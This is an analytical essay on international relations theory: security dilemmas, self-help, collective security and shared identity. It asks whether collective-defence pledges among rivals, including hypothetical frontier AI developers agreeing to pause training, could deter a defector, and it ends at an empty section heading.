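# Can collective-defence pledges among competing actors deter a defector?

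## The question and the terms it needs

A collective-defence pledge is a promise by several independent actors to help any one of them that is attacked. Its purpose is to deter attacks, since an attacker that expects to fight all the members at once may decide to leave each of them alone. States have made similar promises since antiquity, and scholars of international relations still disagree about how often they deter attacks, and why. The question now also bears on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

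Suppose five rivals agree to refrain from something that would profit each of them but endanger them all. They might be states that stop building warships, or developers that put off training a more powerful model. Four keep to the agreement, while the fifth carries on and extends its lead every month. The fifth is a defector, meaning an actor that gains by breaking, or refusing to join, a restraint that the others observe. The question is whether a promise by the other four to act together against any defector would deter it. The answer depends largely on what exactly the four promised and why the fifth went ahead.

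### Anarchy, self-help and the security dilemma

In international relations theory, anarchy means the absence of any authority above the actors that could enforce agreements between them. It does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy trade, sign treaties and often live in peace for generations. Whether frontier developers operate under anarchy depends partly on where they are. Two American companies share a government, while an American company and a Chinese one do not.

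In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) explained why the missing authority matters even when nobody wants a fight. Cooperation that benefits everyone when all take part can bring disaster when some do not. In an example he took from Rousseau, a group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if every man stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Each hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so none has a motive to cheat, but the hunt can still fail because a hunter may suspect that a companion does not understand the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts another member of the party. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then have reason to expect him to leave too.

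Self-help is a situation in which each actor relies only on its own means for its security and treats the others as possible threats. It is one way actors may respond to anarchy, the absence of a central authority above them, though writers often use the two terms as synonyms. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, distinguished them by describing a range of security systems that are possible under anarchy. In a competitive system, each state counts another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, each state looks after itself and is indifferent to how the others fare. Wendt classed both of these as self-help, but not the cooperative system, in which states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all. Whether anarchy pushes actors into self-help is disputed.

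The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. It has few parallels in private life; as Jervis pointed out, a householder who bars the windows alarms only burglars. His example from international politics is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, argued that the risks were unequal, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged the British position half correct. The German navy was indeed a weapon against Britain, but the British tended to forget that in any quarrel they could seize German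 colonies and trade. The case shows that a state's defences can threaten another state even when that other state has hostile purposes.

### Three promises that people run together

Rivals who want protection from one another, or from somebody else, can exchange quite different promises, and the usual labels do little to distinguish them. In *Collective Security*, the historian Roland Stromberg defined the term as a plan for peace through an organisation of sovereign states whose members pledge to defend each other against attack. He noted that people later stretched it to cover narrower arrangements such as the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). In *The Illusions of Collective Security*, an essay from the 1990s, Mark Lagon recalled asking the foreign-policy scholar Michael Mandelbaum whether the term could properly cover threats from outside an alliance's membership. Mandelbaum thought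 the question a quibble. Lagon was right to disagree where deterring a defector is concerned, because the answer determines whether the members have promised to act against one of their own.

A collective-defence pact is a promise by named members to help any member attacked by an outsider. Brett Ashley Leeds, a political scientist who maintains a dataset of alliance treaties, explained in a 2024 article for Good Authority that this promise commits members to defend their partners' sovereignty and territory, with military force if necessary. Friendship alone does not create such a commitment, and the United States has no such pact with Israel, Saudi Arabia or Taiwan. NATO is the best-known case. Article 5 of its treaty, as Rubin (2026) notes, legally obliges all members to assist an ally that suffers an armed attack, though its European members now wonder whether the United States would come.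 That doubt concerns the pact's credibility, which is the probability, as the defector judges it, that members will respond as pledged, and which can fall even if the treaty does not change.

The members of a collective-defence pact guard against a danger from outside the group, whether or not they have a particular enemy in mind. Lagon contrasted NATO during the Cold War, which had identified the Soviet Union and its satellites as the threat, with the 1948 Treaty of Brussels, whose signatories (Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) still feared Germany as well as the Soviet Union.

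Collective security is a promise by all members to act against whichever of them turns aggressor. Any member could be the target or an ally, and nobody knows beforehand which. Lagon's standard example is the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded to keep the peace. Tsagourias and White's *Collective Security* describes a much older example, the Delphic Amphictyony, a religious association in ancient Greece whose members swore not to destroy any member city and to take revenge on offenders. Members who swear such an oath take on more than they would in a pact against outsiders, since they may one day have to punish a friend.

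A conditional restraint pledge is a promise to hold back as long as the others verifiably do the same. It does not require anyone to promise to rescue or punish others. As Jervis reasoned, each actor would willingly give up the power to defect if the others did too, but should keep it if they keep theirs. Arms-control treaties often work this way. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each scrapped a class of missiles on condition that the other did the same, with inspectors to check.

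The table sets the promises side by side. The AI examples are hypothetical.

| Promise | Who is protected | What triggers it | What members must do | State example | AI example (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective-defence pact | The named members | An outsider attacks a member | Help the victim, by force if necessary | NATO | A mutual-aid pact against theft of models by outsiders |
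| Collective security | Every member, against every other | A member turns aggressor | Act together against that member | League of Nations | A joint boycott of any signatory that attacks another |
| Conditional restraint pledge | Everyone who gains from the shared restraint | A party stops holding back, or the others can no longer verify that it does | Nothing further; each is free to resume | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | A matched pause in training |

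The differences matter most when a promise does not cover the case at hand. A pact against outsiders gives no protection from a signatory. A conditional restraint pledge covers a signatory that cheats, but its only penalty is that the others may also stop holding back, which may not deter a defector that is already well ahead. Rivals can combine promises, for instance by agreeing both to hold back and to penalise anyone who does not. Until they agree to the penalty, they have only a conditional restraint pledge.

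### Why actors defect

Actors can break the same agreement for different reasons. An aggressor is disposed to gain at the others' expense even when they do not threaten it. An opportunist has no such settled purpose and defects only when doing so carries little risk, for example when nobody is watching or the others seem unlikely to respond. A frightened defector would prefer that everyone, itself included, kept the agreement, but it defects because it expects the others to and does not want to be the last one still complying.

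Jervis compared two games that make the difference between these defectors precise. In each game, every actor either holds back or defects. The frightened defector has the preferences of a player in the Stag Hunt, who ranks the outcomes from best to worst as follows: all hold back; it defects alone; all defect; it holds back alone. The aggressor and the opportunist, when tempted, have the preferences of a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who ranks defecting alone first and all holding back second. Jervis ranked the outcomes but did not score them, so this report uses invented scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 to show what the rankings imply.

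In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that defecting earns 4 points and restraint earns 3 if the others hold back, and that defecting earns 2 and restraint earns 1 if the others defect. Defecting earns one point more either way, so assurances about the others' good intentions don't remove the incentive to defect, but a penalty can. If a potential defector expects a response with probability *p*, and the response would take away *C* points, it does better to hold back when *p* × *C* is greater than 1. At a one-in-four chance of a response, the penalty has to exceed 4 points. If defecting earned 3 points more than restraint, the penalty would have to exceed 12. A threat can therefore work against both the opportunist and the aggressor, though not equally well. A modest threat may be enough for an opportunist, but an aggressor still wants what it wanted before and will reconsider defecting whenever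 the response becomes less likely or less severe.

The frightened defector's best choice depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to the others' holding back. Restraint earns it 4 if they hold back and 1 if they do not, an average of 1 + 3*q*. Defection earns it 3 if they hold back and 2 if they do not, an average of 2 + *q*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *q* is above one half, and anything that raises its confidence in the others can persuade it to hold back without a threat. A guarantee against the worst outcome also helps. If the others promise to compensate it for part of its loss, so that holding back alone is worth 1.5 instead of 1, a *q* of just over one third is enough. Jervis described a proposal of this kind for white Rhodesians in the 1970s. He argued that a guarantee of fair payment for the property of those who left would have made more of them stay, because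 nobody would have needed to rush to leave before the others.

In theory, a penalty would also deter a frightened defector, but the means of punishing it are usually also the means of attacking it. When it sees the others arming or organising against it, it cannot be sure whether they are making a conditional threat or planning to attack. Its estimate of *q* falls, and the threat causes the defection it was meant to prevent. Anyone who tries to deter an actor that is merely afraid faces this security dilemma. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones in the same way. The standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, but the choice is less simple for an insecure state because policymakers must account for the security dilemma.

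Frightened actors also tend to overlook the option of restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum weighed whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and he favoured building. He never considered that neither might build, and Jervis remarked that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

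A defector's motives are hard to identify, because an aggressor has every reason to pass itself off as frightened. Motives can also be mixed. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, it saw an opening in Iran's disarray and also feared that the Iranian revolution would spread. Motives may also change over time. Wendt distinguished aggression that comes from a state's own make-up, which other states can do little to alter, from aggression that a state has learned from earlier mistreatment, which reassurance might eventually undo. Reassuring an aggressor gives it time and an opening, while threatening a frightened actor confirms its fears. In the earlier *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser complained that analysts recommend the wrong military strategy when they ignore how a strategy affects an adversary's goals and the adversary's view of the defender's resolve.

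### Where the three views part

On one view, a single aggressor is enough to force everyone into self-help, because under anarchy nobody can guarantee a rescue. Wendt set out this argument and found it powerful, but he denied that it holds in every anarchy. He favoured a second view, based on collective identity, in which members see an injury to one as an injury to themselves and so need no separate reward for helping. On the third view, a pledge can deter without collective identity if the defector finds it credible and expects to lose more than it gains by defying it.

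These views lead to different predictions, at least some of which can be checked. Once an aggressor appears, do the others unite against it, or does each attend only to its own defence? When a member calls for help, do the others come even if they have nothing of their own at stake, and does their sense of community predict this better than what they would lose by breaking their word? Do aggressors attack members of a credible pact less often than they attack similar states without one?

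The question underlying these is how many defectors are aggressors and how many act out of fear. Jervis argued in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that realists, who stress the competition that anarchy breeds, and neoliberals, who expect more from institutions, disagree about how much conflict is unnecessary given that states seek security, rather than about how much conflict there is.

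## The view that one aggressor forces everyone into self-help

On the most pessimistic of the three views, a single aggressor is enough to make everyone arm and compete, even actors that would otherwise have left one another alone. This would happen however many of the defectors were only frightened. A pledge of common defence would then fail when its members needed it, because each would be protecting only itself.

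### The argument, premise by premise

Although Wendt went on to dispute the conclusion, he put the argument bluntly: "One predator will best a hundred pacifists because anarchy provides no guarantees."

1. Under anarchy, no actor can count on anyone else to rescue it or to restrain its attacker.
2. At least one actor is an aggressor.
3. An actor that does not meet aggression in kind ends up weakened, subjugated or destroyed.
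4. Every actor wants to survive.

Therefore every actor must compete for power, even if it would rather not. This conclusion depends on the usually unstated assumption that actors want to survive, since a community of pacifists might rather die than fight.

Wendt remarked that the argument is powerful partly because it assumes so little. Classical realists such as Thomas Hobbes and Hans Morgenthau traced the struggle for power to human nature, so a critic could answer them by pointing to contented, unambitious countries. That reply fails here, because the conclusion follows even if ninety-nine actors in a hundred are peaceful. It also does not matter whether the hundredth is aggressive because of biology, domestic politics or past mistreatment.

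The pessimistic view is also stronger for larger groups, which are more likely to include at least one aggressor. Suppose that each actor independently has a 2 per cent chance of being an aggressor (an invented figure). The chance that at least one is an aggressor is then about 10 per cent among five actors and about 45 per cent among thirty.

However, an occasional aggressor explains why its neighbours arm while it is present, but not why they should compete for ever. Wendt suspected that classical realists assumed an unchanging lust for power because neither anarchy nor the occasional aggressor could justify such relentless pessimism.

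### Waltz's stronger claim

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, eventually dropped the aggressor from his explanation of self-help. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he still treated anarchy as a permissive cause of war, one that allows war but does not bring it about. The impulse to war came from human nature or the internal politics of particular states. Wendt objected that even in this book Waltz slid from the claim that war is always possible to the much stronger claim that it may break out at any moment.

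By the time of *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz was deriving self-help from the structure of the international system. He compared that system to a market, which forms when units that each look after themselves begin to interact. Competition then eliminates or weakens states that perform badly, and socialisation leads the rest to copy the successful ones. On Waltz's account, a state can end up in a contest that nobody meant to start, just as a shopkeeper can go bankrupt without anyone wishing him ill.

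Randall Schweller replied in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that states would have little to fear without an aggressor. If all states sought only security and knew this about one another, they would have no security dilemma and no reason to compete. If all were aggressors and knew it, they would be in danger but still have no dilemma, because none would be arming against an imagined threat. Schweller concluded that neorealists had left out the aggressor, the actor that makes anarchy dangerous.

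Other critics, including Wendt, accused Waltz of circular reasoning. They argued that he had tacitly assumed that states are selfish and then presented their selfish behaviour as a result of anarchy. Davide Fiammenghi (2018) defended Waltz in *"Anarchy is what states make of it": true in a trivial sense; otherwise, wrong*, arguing that Waltz assumed only that not all states are permanently peaceful. On this reading, the system stays competitive unless all or almost all states become peaceful and remain so.

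Fiammenghi gives the example of three states, *a*, *b* and *c*, with different characters. Dealing with *b* may push *a* to ally with *c*, even though *a* finds *c*'s ideology repugnant. Centuries later, three quite different states may end up in the same pattern. None of them needs to be selfish for this to happen, because *a* is responding to its situation. Fiammenghi adds that Schweller misread Waltz, who wrote about peaceful states as well as states with unlimited ambitions, and that the political scientist James Fearon had pointed out the error in 1998.

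The defence answers the charge of circularity, but it also brings Waltz much closer to the aggressor argument than his reputation suggests. A system in which "not all states are permanently peaceful" is one in which some state is an aggressor or might become one. Only the word "permanently" still sets his position apart, and the historical record supports Fiammenghi on that point. France mediated the Peace of Belgrade in 1739, yet in the War of the Austrian Succession, which began the following year, it threatened the existence of another major power. Germany changed in the opposite direction after 1945. A neighbour's peaceful behaviour today is therefore imperfect evidence of how it will behave over the next decade.

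In *Anarchy and identity*, Jonathan Mercer argued that self-help has a psychological origin. He used social identity theory, which studies how belonging to a group shapes people's attitudes to outsiders, to argue that relations between states are inherently competitive. If he is right, even a world without aggressors would not stay cooperative for long. But a tendency to compete is much weaker than a willingness to conquer, and only a willingness to conquer puts a neighbour's survival at risk.

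### The parable of the tribes

The fullest account of how one aggressor changes everybody else comes from outside academic international relations. Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, imagined a group of tribes living within reach of one another. They can all live in peace if all choose it. Suppose, though, that one is ambitious for conquest and strong enough to attempt it. Schmookler allowed its neighbours four fates:

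- Destruction: the aggressor kills a tribe's people and takes its land.
- Absorption: it subjugates a tribe and remakes it to serve the conqueror.
- Withdrawal: a tribe flees to some poor and inaccessible place, and the aggressor's empire expands into the territory left behind.
- Imitation: a tribe defends itself successfully, but only by adopting the organisation or weapons that made the aggressor formidable.

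In each case, what Schmookler called the ways of power spread further through the system. He compared power to a contaminant that gradually reaches every competing society. Peace requires every tribe to choose it, because any one tribe can impose the struggle on all. Over the centuries, the societies that are best at competing survive, and these may not be the ones where people would most like to live.

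Imitation is the most disturbing of these fates because it happens to the tribes that win. In 2017, Schmookler and Jack Miles, the editor who had sponsored the book, discussed Japan, which industrialised to defend itself against the industrial West. Miles had been reading a Japanese memoir, according to which Japan saw its wartime empire in East Asia as its own version of the Western colonial empires. On that account, Japan went from copying the West's means of defence to copying its conquests.

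Not every defender goes so far. Belgium fought in reaction to Germany's invasion in May 1940 but, as Fiammenghi observes, had no wish to threaten the existence of other states. The argument from a single aggressor requires only that defenders match the aggressor's means. Schmookler's contamination argument also requires that the defenders' character change, which is harder to establish.

Schmookler himself conceded that conquest among modern societies seems to transform the conquered only to a limited extent, citing wars among Europe's industrial powers and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He expected the greatest change where the victor had won because a major cultural difference made it more powerful. He also granted that the historical trend towards more powerful societies does not prove his case, because many of the same developments served purposes unrelated to competition. He considered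 selection for power an extremely important force in history, but not the only one.

The parable also makes failing to compete look deadlier than it has usually been for modern states. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt held that hardly any states had died since 1648 and that small ones were thriving. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected that powerful countries have easier ways than conquest to control weak ones. Fiammenghi agrees, and adds that Hitler would probably have won without American intervention, in which case few European states might have survived. The record therefore supports a qualified version of the third premise. States that do not compete usually survive, though often with less freedom than they appear to have, and occasionally they face an aggressor that would destroy them if no one stopped it.

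### Is a possible aggressor enough?

So far the aggressor has been real and known to everyone, but often nobody knows whether there is one. Wendt considered two actors that meet for the first time. Each wants to survive, and neither has been harmed by the other. A realist would advise each to assume the worst, since a mistake could be fatal. Wendt answered that fatal mistakes are possible inside any society too, and that social life would be impossible if people acted on the worst possible outcome instead of the probable one.

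Wendt's example was a visit from an alien civilisation. In his account, humans would have no basis for judging how likely the aliens were to be hostile before their first gesture. If a thousand spaceships arrived and destroyed New York, humans would know the aliens were hostile. If one ship came and its crew seemed to offer peace, humans would stay alert but would probably try to reassure the visitors, if only to avoid making a dangerous enemy.

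John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, takes the opposite view. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he started from five assumptions: there is no authority above states; great powers have some capacity to attack one another; they can never be certain of one another's intentions; they put survival first; and they are rational. None of these assumes that any state is an aggressor, but Mearsheimer concluded that great powers will seek every advantage over their rivals, because a state that cannot rule out an attack has to be ready for one. A reckless state can also be as dangerous as a greedy one. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer argued that Waltz's assumption that states often behave recklessly implies a more competitive world than Waltz's theory describes.

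An invented example shows where Mearsheimer and Wendt disagree. Suppose a state loses 5 points by arming, and an attack would take 100 points from it if it is unarmed or 30 if it is armed. If the chance of attack is 10 per cent, the state loses 10 points on average by staying unarmed and 8 by arming (5 for the weapons and 3 for the remaining risk), so it should arm. But if its weapons frighten a neighbour and raise the chance of attack to 20 per cent, it loses 11 points on average by arming and should stay unarmed. Wendt's point about probabilities holds in this case, because the possibility of attack does not by itself determine whether the state should arm.

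If an attack would destroy the unarmed state, a loss set here at 1,000 points, staying unarmed loses 100 points on average, while arming loses only 11, even after counting the neighbour's alarm. As the possible loss grows, a smaller chance of facing an aggressor is enough to justify arming. Mearsheimer's conclusion is therefore most plausible when defeat would be total and irreversible, and much less plausible when a victim could recover from a first attack and respond.

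Norbert Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects that the assumption of uncertainty is either untenable or insufficient, depending on how one interprets it. If it means that states know nothing of one another's intentions, it is false, as Canada's relaxed attitude to American military power shows. If it means only that states can never be completely certain of those intentions, it is true, but such certainty is impossible about nearly everything, and a state still has to judge how likely an attack is.

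### Can peaceful states recognise one another?

Uncertainty would do far less harm if peaceful states could identify each other. Andrew Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other* (1997) that states that want only security can generally make this known, and that wars usually happen because some state wanted more than security.

To show that it is peaceful, a state has to do something that would hurt an aggressor more than it hurts a peaceful state. Talk is not enough, since an aggressor can also profess peace. Suppose that a peaceful state loses only 1 point by scrapping some offensive weapons, because it had no plans to use them, while an aggressor loses 5, because it did. If the others' trust is worth 3 points to either state, scrapping the weapons leaves the peaceful state 2 points ahead and the aggressor 2 points behind. Only the peaceful state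 would scrap them, so the others can safely trust a state that does.

The method fails if trust is worth much more to the aggressor. At 10 points, perhaps because trusting neighbours leave their borders open, the aggressor will scrap the weapons too, so scrapping them no longer distinguishes a peaceful state from an aggressor. A larger sacrifice might expose the aggressor, but a peaceful state may not dare to make one before it knows whom it is dealing with. Kydd later suggested that wary states can begin with steps that are small enough to risk but involve enough sacrifice to reveal something about their intentions, and attempt more ambitious cooperation as trust grows.

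*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments on Kydd's model. Signals affected behaviour in the direction Kydd predicted, but participants cooperated significantly less often than the model implies, and success depended heavily on how much they trusted one another at the outset. These results may not carry over to governments, which have intelligence services and longer memories but also more to lose. Still, reassurance seems to work least well where trust is scarcest, which is a problem for anyone who hopes it can begin without trust.

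*Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* adds a further complication by modelling states whose preferences for or against cooperation can change through their dealings with others. In that model, an honest signal reveals what a state wants now, but not what it will want after years of good or bad treatment.

Kydd argues that peaceful states that can recognise one another need not compete merely because anarchy leaves them unprotected. This objection is weaker against the single-aggressor argument than against the theories of Waltz and Mearsheimer, which do not depend on an aggressor. If security seekers do not fight each other, a war is good evidence of a real aggressor, and other states still face that threat after they recognise it.

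### Do the victims stand alone?

The hundred pacifists in Wendt's sentence lose because none of them fights, so they would lose even if they acted together. Most peaceful states, by contrast, have armies and would use them. To conclude that each must rely on its own means, one must also assume that they will not combine. The four premises do not establish this, since a state with no guarantee of rescue may still be rescued.

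Waltz did not make this assumption. He used a looser notion of self-help that included alliances as well as a state's own resources. *The Security Curve and International Politics*, also by Fiammenghi, takes up Waltz's observation that weakness can invite attack while excessive strength can lead others to arm and pool their efforts. More power makes a state safer up to a point and less safe beyond it, a risk that an aggressor also runs if it keeps expanding.

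Schmookler's tribes, by contrast, face the aggressor one at a time. If the aggressor has a strength of 3 and each of nine neighbours has a strength of 1, it can defeat any of them alone, but together they outmatch it by three to one. If it gains the full strength of every tribe it conquers, it will have a strength of 6 after three conquests, equal to that of the six tribes still free. After a fourth, it is stronger than all the rest combined. If controlling conquered people takes so much effort that the aggressor gains only half of each victim's strength, the two sides are equal after four conquests. Either way, the neighbours have some time to combine, but each has a reason to let the others fight first.

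Wendt accepted that in a world of only two actors, the victim of an aggressor must rely on itself or suffer the consequences. With more than two, he thought, the outcome depends on how far they already identify with one another. Mearsheimer doubts that states can trust one another enough for collective security to work. But alliances of convenience have formed without much trust or any shared identity. Britain and the United States fought Nazi Germany alongside the Soviet Union, much as *a* joins *c* against *b* in Fiammenghi's example, and the partners fell out soon after they had won. Schmookler maintained that only power can stop power. Several states together supplied the power that stopped Germany, and some of Germany's victims could not have supplied it themselves.

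## The view that a shared identity makes defence collective

An aggressor's neighbours can often outmatch it together, but each would rather leave the fighting to the others. Wendt thought that a shared identity could remove this temptation, because a member that stayed out of the fighting while its neighbour fell would see the fall as its own loss too. He therefore accepted that a single aggressor forces everyone into self-help in some anarchies but not in others, depending on five conditions.

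### Five conditions

The number of actors matters because the rest of Wendt's answer requires at least one bystander whom the victim can call on for help.

The bystanders' response depends partly on when the aggressor appears. If it appears soon after the actors first meet, its victims defend themselves individually and combine only once they recognise a common threat. If it appears after a long history of hostility, they may not combine at all, because potential allies expect to be betrayed. Those that do combine are likely to fall out once the aggressor has gone. After a long history of good treatment, the aggressor may confront actors who already think of themselves as a group.

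That feeling must also be strong, since decades of peace can leave neighbours indifferent to one another. Where it is strong, Wendt expected members to defend a victim even if the aggressor posed no present threat to them. Britain and the Soviet Union offered each other nothing like this in the 1930s and became allies only after Germany had attacked both.

Loyalty cannot make up for weakness, however. An aggressor that is stronger than the whole group will defeat it even if every member fights.

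The remaining condition is that the aggressor learned its aggression from earlier mistreatment and so might unlearn it. If it did not, the other states will have to keep competing until someone destroys the aggressor or it changes from within. Wendt suggested Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as states that had learned aggression this way. Germany is an awkward example for the hope that aggression can be unlearned, because Britain and France made large concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938 and he occupied most of what remained of Czechoslovakia the following March.

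The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev suits the argument better. On Wendt's account, Soviet leaders first stopped believing Lenin's theory that capitalist and socialist states must clash, partly because their economy was falling behind and partly because the West had reassured them that it would not invade. They then recognised that their own aggression had helped to sustain the conflict. Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe, accepted deeper cuts in weapons than he asked of the West, and treated Western governments as partners in the hope that they would become so. The attempt also depended on the West, since unreciprocated concessions would only have left the Soviet Union exposed. Gorbachev also cut his army because the state was running out of money to pay for it.

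### Twenty states and one aggressor

A hypothetical example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose an aggressor has a strength of 10, twenty other states each have a strength of 1, and the stronger side always wins. The aggressor can conquer the states one at a time if each fights alone, but it loses by 20 to 10 if all of them fight when it attacks the first. As with Schmookler's tribes, the states cannot wait long to join forces, because each conquest may add to the aggressor's strength.

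The first victim can win with the help of ten of the other nineteen members. Suppose each of the nineteen decides independently and has a 30 per cent chance of coming to help. The victim then gets its ten helpers about 3 times in 100. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the victim gets them half the time, and at 70 per cent it gets them about 97 times in 100. A rise from 30 to 70 per cent therefore takes the group from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory, even though its members are still far from perfectly loyal. Real states watch one another before they decide, though, so a few early refusals could undo the whole defence.

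A shared identity makes a bystander more likely to help because the bystander counts part of the victim's loss as its own. Suppose that a conquered victim loses 100 points, that each bystander loses 2 by sending help, and that one bystander's help raises the chance of rescue by 10 percentage points. A bystander that cares only about itself would lose 2 points by helping and gain nothing. If it gave the victim's loss a quarter of the weight of its own, it would gain 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 it loses, so it would send help.

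In a large group, one bystander's help may raise the chance of rescue by only 1 percentage point. Even a bystander that cares about the victim as much as about itself would then give up 2 points to gain 1, so sympathy alone would not justify helping. Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* describes something stronger than sympathy, a collective identity that leads members to calculate for the group. If nineteen members contribute, the group loses 38 points and saves 100, so it should fight, and each member does its part.

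None of this would save the twenty states from an aggressor with a strength of 25. Wendt conceded that the group would then be in the same position as a lone victim, and that balance-of-power politics would return. To hold the aggressor off, each state would have to increase its strength by more than a quarter. A shared identity would still help them arm without alarming one another, but they would be competing for power all the same.

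### Allies and friends

States that fight on the same side need not share an identity. Wendt called states friends if they expect each other to follow two rules: they settle disputes with each other without war or the threat of war, and they fight as a team if an outsider threatens any one of them. States can follow one rule without the other. For instance, a state can live in peace with a neighbour without caring what happens to it. Allies may do everything that friends do, but they expect the arrangement to end and prepare in case they later fight each other.

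The political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues studied the rule of peace in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They used the term "security community" for a group whose members have real assurance that they will settle their disputes without fighting. Some such communities have merged under one government, while in others, which Deutsch called pluralistic, the members remain independent. Wendt noted that Deutsch's team found the pluralistic communities had kept the peace better. Civil wars show that a common government does not guarantee peace, and states can keep the peace without one. Wendt's example was the United States and Canada, which had quarrelled over fishing, trade and the environment without the United States considering using its far greater military power.

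Only some security communities defend their members. In *Security Communities* (1998), Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett distinguished loosely coupled communities, whose members expect only peaceful behaviour from one another, from tightly coupled ones, whose members also aid each other and share some system of rule. Members of a loosely coupled community can therefore be at peace with one another without helping a member that is attacked from outside.

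Wendt called the system of mutual aid collective security, but he was thinking chiefly of threats from outsiders, including former members that had renounced the group's norms. The friendly states he describes have something closer to an open-ended collective-defence pact than to a promise to punish a member. Friendship may even make such punishment harder, since members who identify with one another will be slow to believe that a friend has become an aggressor.

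Observers can't easily tell from behaviour alone whether states are friends in the full sense. Some states keep the two rules because stronger states force them to, and others because it serves their interests. Wendt held that a state has a collective identity only if it accepts the rules as legitimate and counts the others' security as part of its own. Even then, the identity covers only particular partners and dangers. Germany may identify with France's security without caring much about Brazil's, and hardly any state will sacrifice its own basic needs for a friend.

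### Where a shared identity could come from

Scholars of cooperation have often followed the economist Mancur Olson in asking how to get selfish actors to contribute to a common good. Wendt (1994), in *Collective Identity Formation and the International State*, objected that this approach assumes states are selfish when it ought to test whether they are, and argued that states' dealings with one another can change what they want. In his account, a state that keeps receiving help from another, with nothing obvious asked for in return, begins to see itself as that state's friend, much as a child forms a picture of itself from how others treat it.

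In this account, friendly behaviour explains the shared identity and the identity explains the friendly behaviour. Wendt thought this apparent circularity harmless, because states can start to cooperate for selfish reasons and only later come to value the relationship for itself. He named four causes that could start the process: interdependence, common fate, homogeneity and self-restraint. Any one of the first three is enough if self-restraint is also present.

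Actors are interdependent when the result for each depends on what the others choose. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. Its success showed that selfish players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation. Wendt argued that people can do better than the programs because they can talk. If they discuss what "we" should do, they may begin to trust one another before they have any track record. The effect fades as the number of actors grows and their ties weaken, so he gave most weight to pairs of important neighbours, such as France and Germany. He did not think interdependence was enough by itself, because it also gives each side more ways to exploit the other.

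Common fate means that each actor's welfare depends on what happens to the whole group, usually because of some third party. Native American peoples shared a fate at the hands of Europeans whether or not they had dealings with one another. Many did not see it that way, and in the early nineteenth century the Shawnee leader Tecumseh travelled widely to persuade them to unite. Wendt also acknowledged a difficulty familiar from evolutionary biology, which is that a group of altruists will usually beat a group of egoists, but an egoist within the altruistic group does best because it benefits from the victory without sharing the sacrifice. A common enemy therefore gives a group a reason to unite, but each member still has a reason to free-ride.

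Homogeneity has the weakest record of the four. States with similar institutions may quarrel less and find it easier to see themselves as the same kind. But Wendt himself pointed out that Europe's monarchies were very similar and fought for centuries, until a shared fear of revolution brought them together in the Concert of Europe. Arab states shared a language, a religion and an ideology of unity, yet achieved little unity. Similar actors also have less to offer one another, because each can already do what the others do.

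Self-restraint matters because the closer actors become, the more each has to fear from the others. Wendt thought a state would give others some responsibility for its security only if it trusted them not to abuse it. States can earn such trust by following shared rules until doing so becomes habitual, or by carrying habits of peaceful compromise from domestic politics into foreign policy, as he thought democracies do. They can also bind themselves by giving something up and asking for nothing in return.

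One of Wendt's examples of self-binding was Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States pledged to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a far larger scale in 2022. Wendt had cautioned that self-binding makes sense only for a state that does not expect to suffer badly from it.

### Group identity in the laboratory

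Wendt supported his claim that a collective identity reduces free-riding by citing work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and the political scientists Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell, who tested whether people will make sacrifices for a group that has only just formed. In one set of experiments, they randomly divided fourteen strangers into two groups of seven and gave each person six dollars. Each person could keep the money or give it away, and the experimenters doubled whatever was given and shared it among other people. If all seven members of a group gave to one another, each ended up with twelve dollars, but a member could get more by keeping the six and collecting a share of what the others gave. The choice was anonymous and nobody played twice, so a selfish player had no reason to give.

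Without discussion, well under half gave their money away. When the members of a group could talk first and the money would stay within the group, more than three-quarters gave. When the money would go to the seven people in the other group, most kept it even after a discussion, so talking had not simply made them more generous to everybody. The players were assigned to groups at random, so they had no earlier loyalties to their group.

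The discussions often produced promises, so people may have given to keep their word rather than because they shared an identity. The researchers found that promises went with higher giving only in groups where every member had promised. That result fits a shared identity, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people are willing to keep their word once they expect everyone else to. The experiment is also a weak guide to war, because the players had only a few dollars at stake and answered to nobody, whereas a government that sends soldiers abroad has to explain itself at home.

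### Does every group need an outsider?

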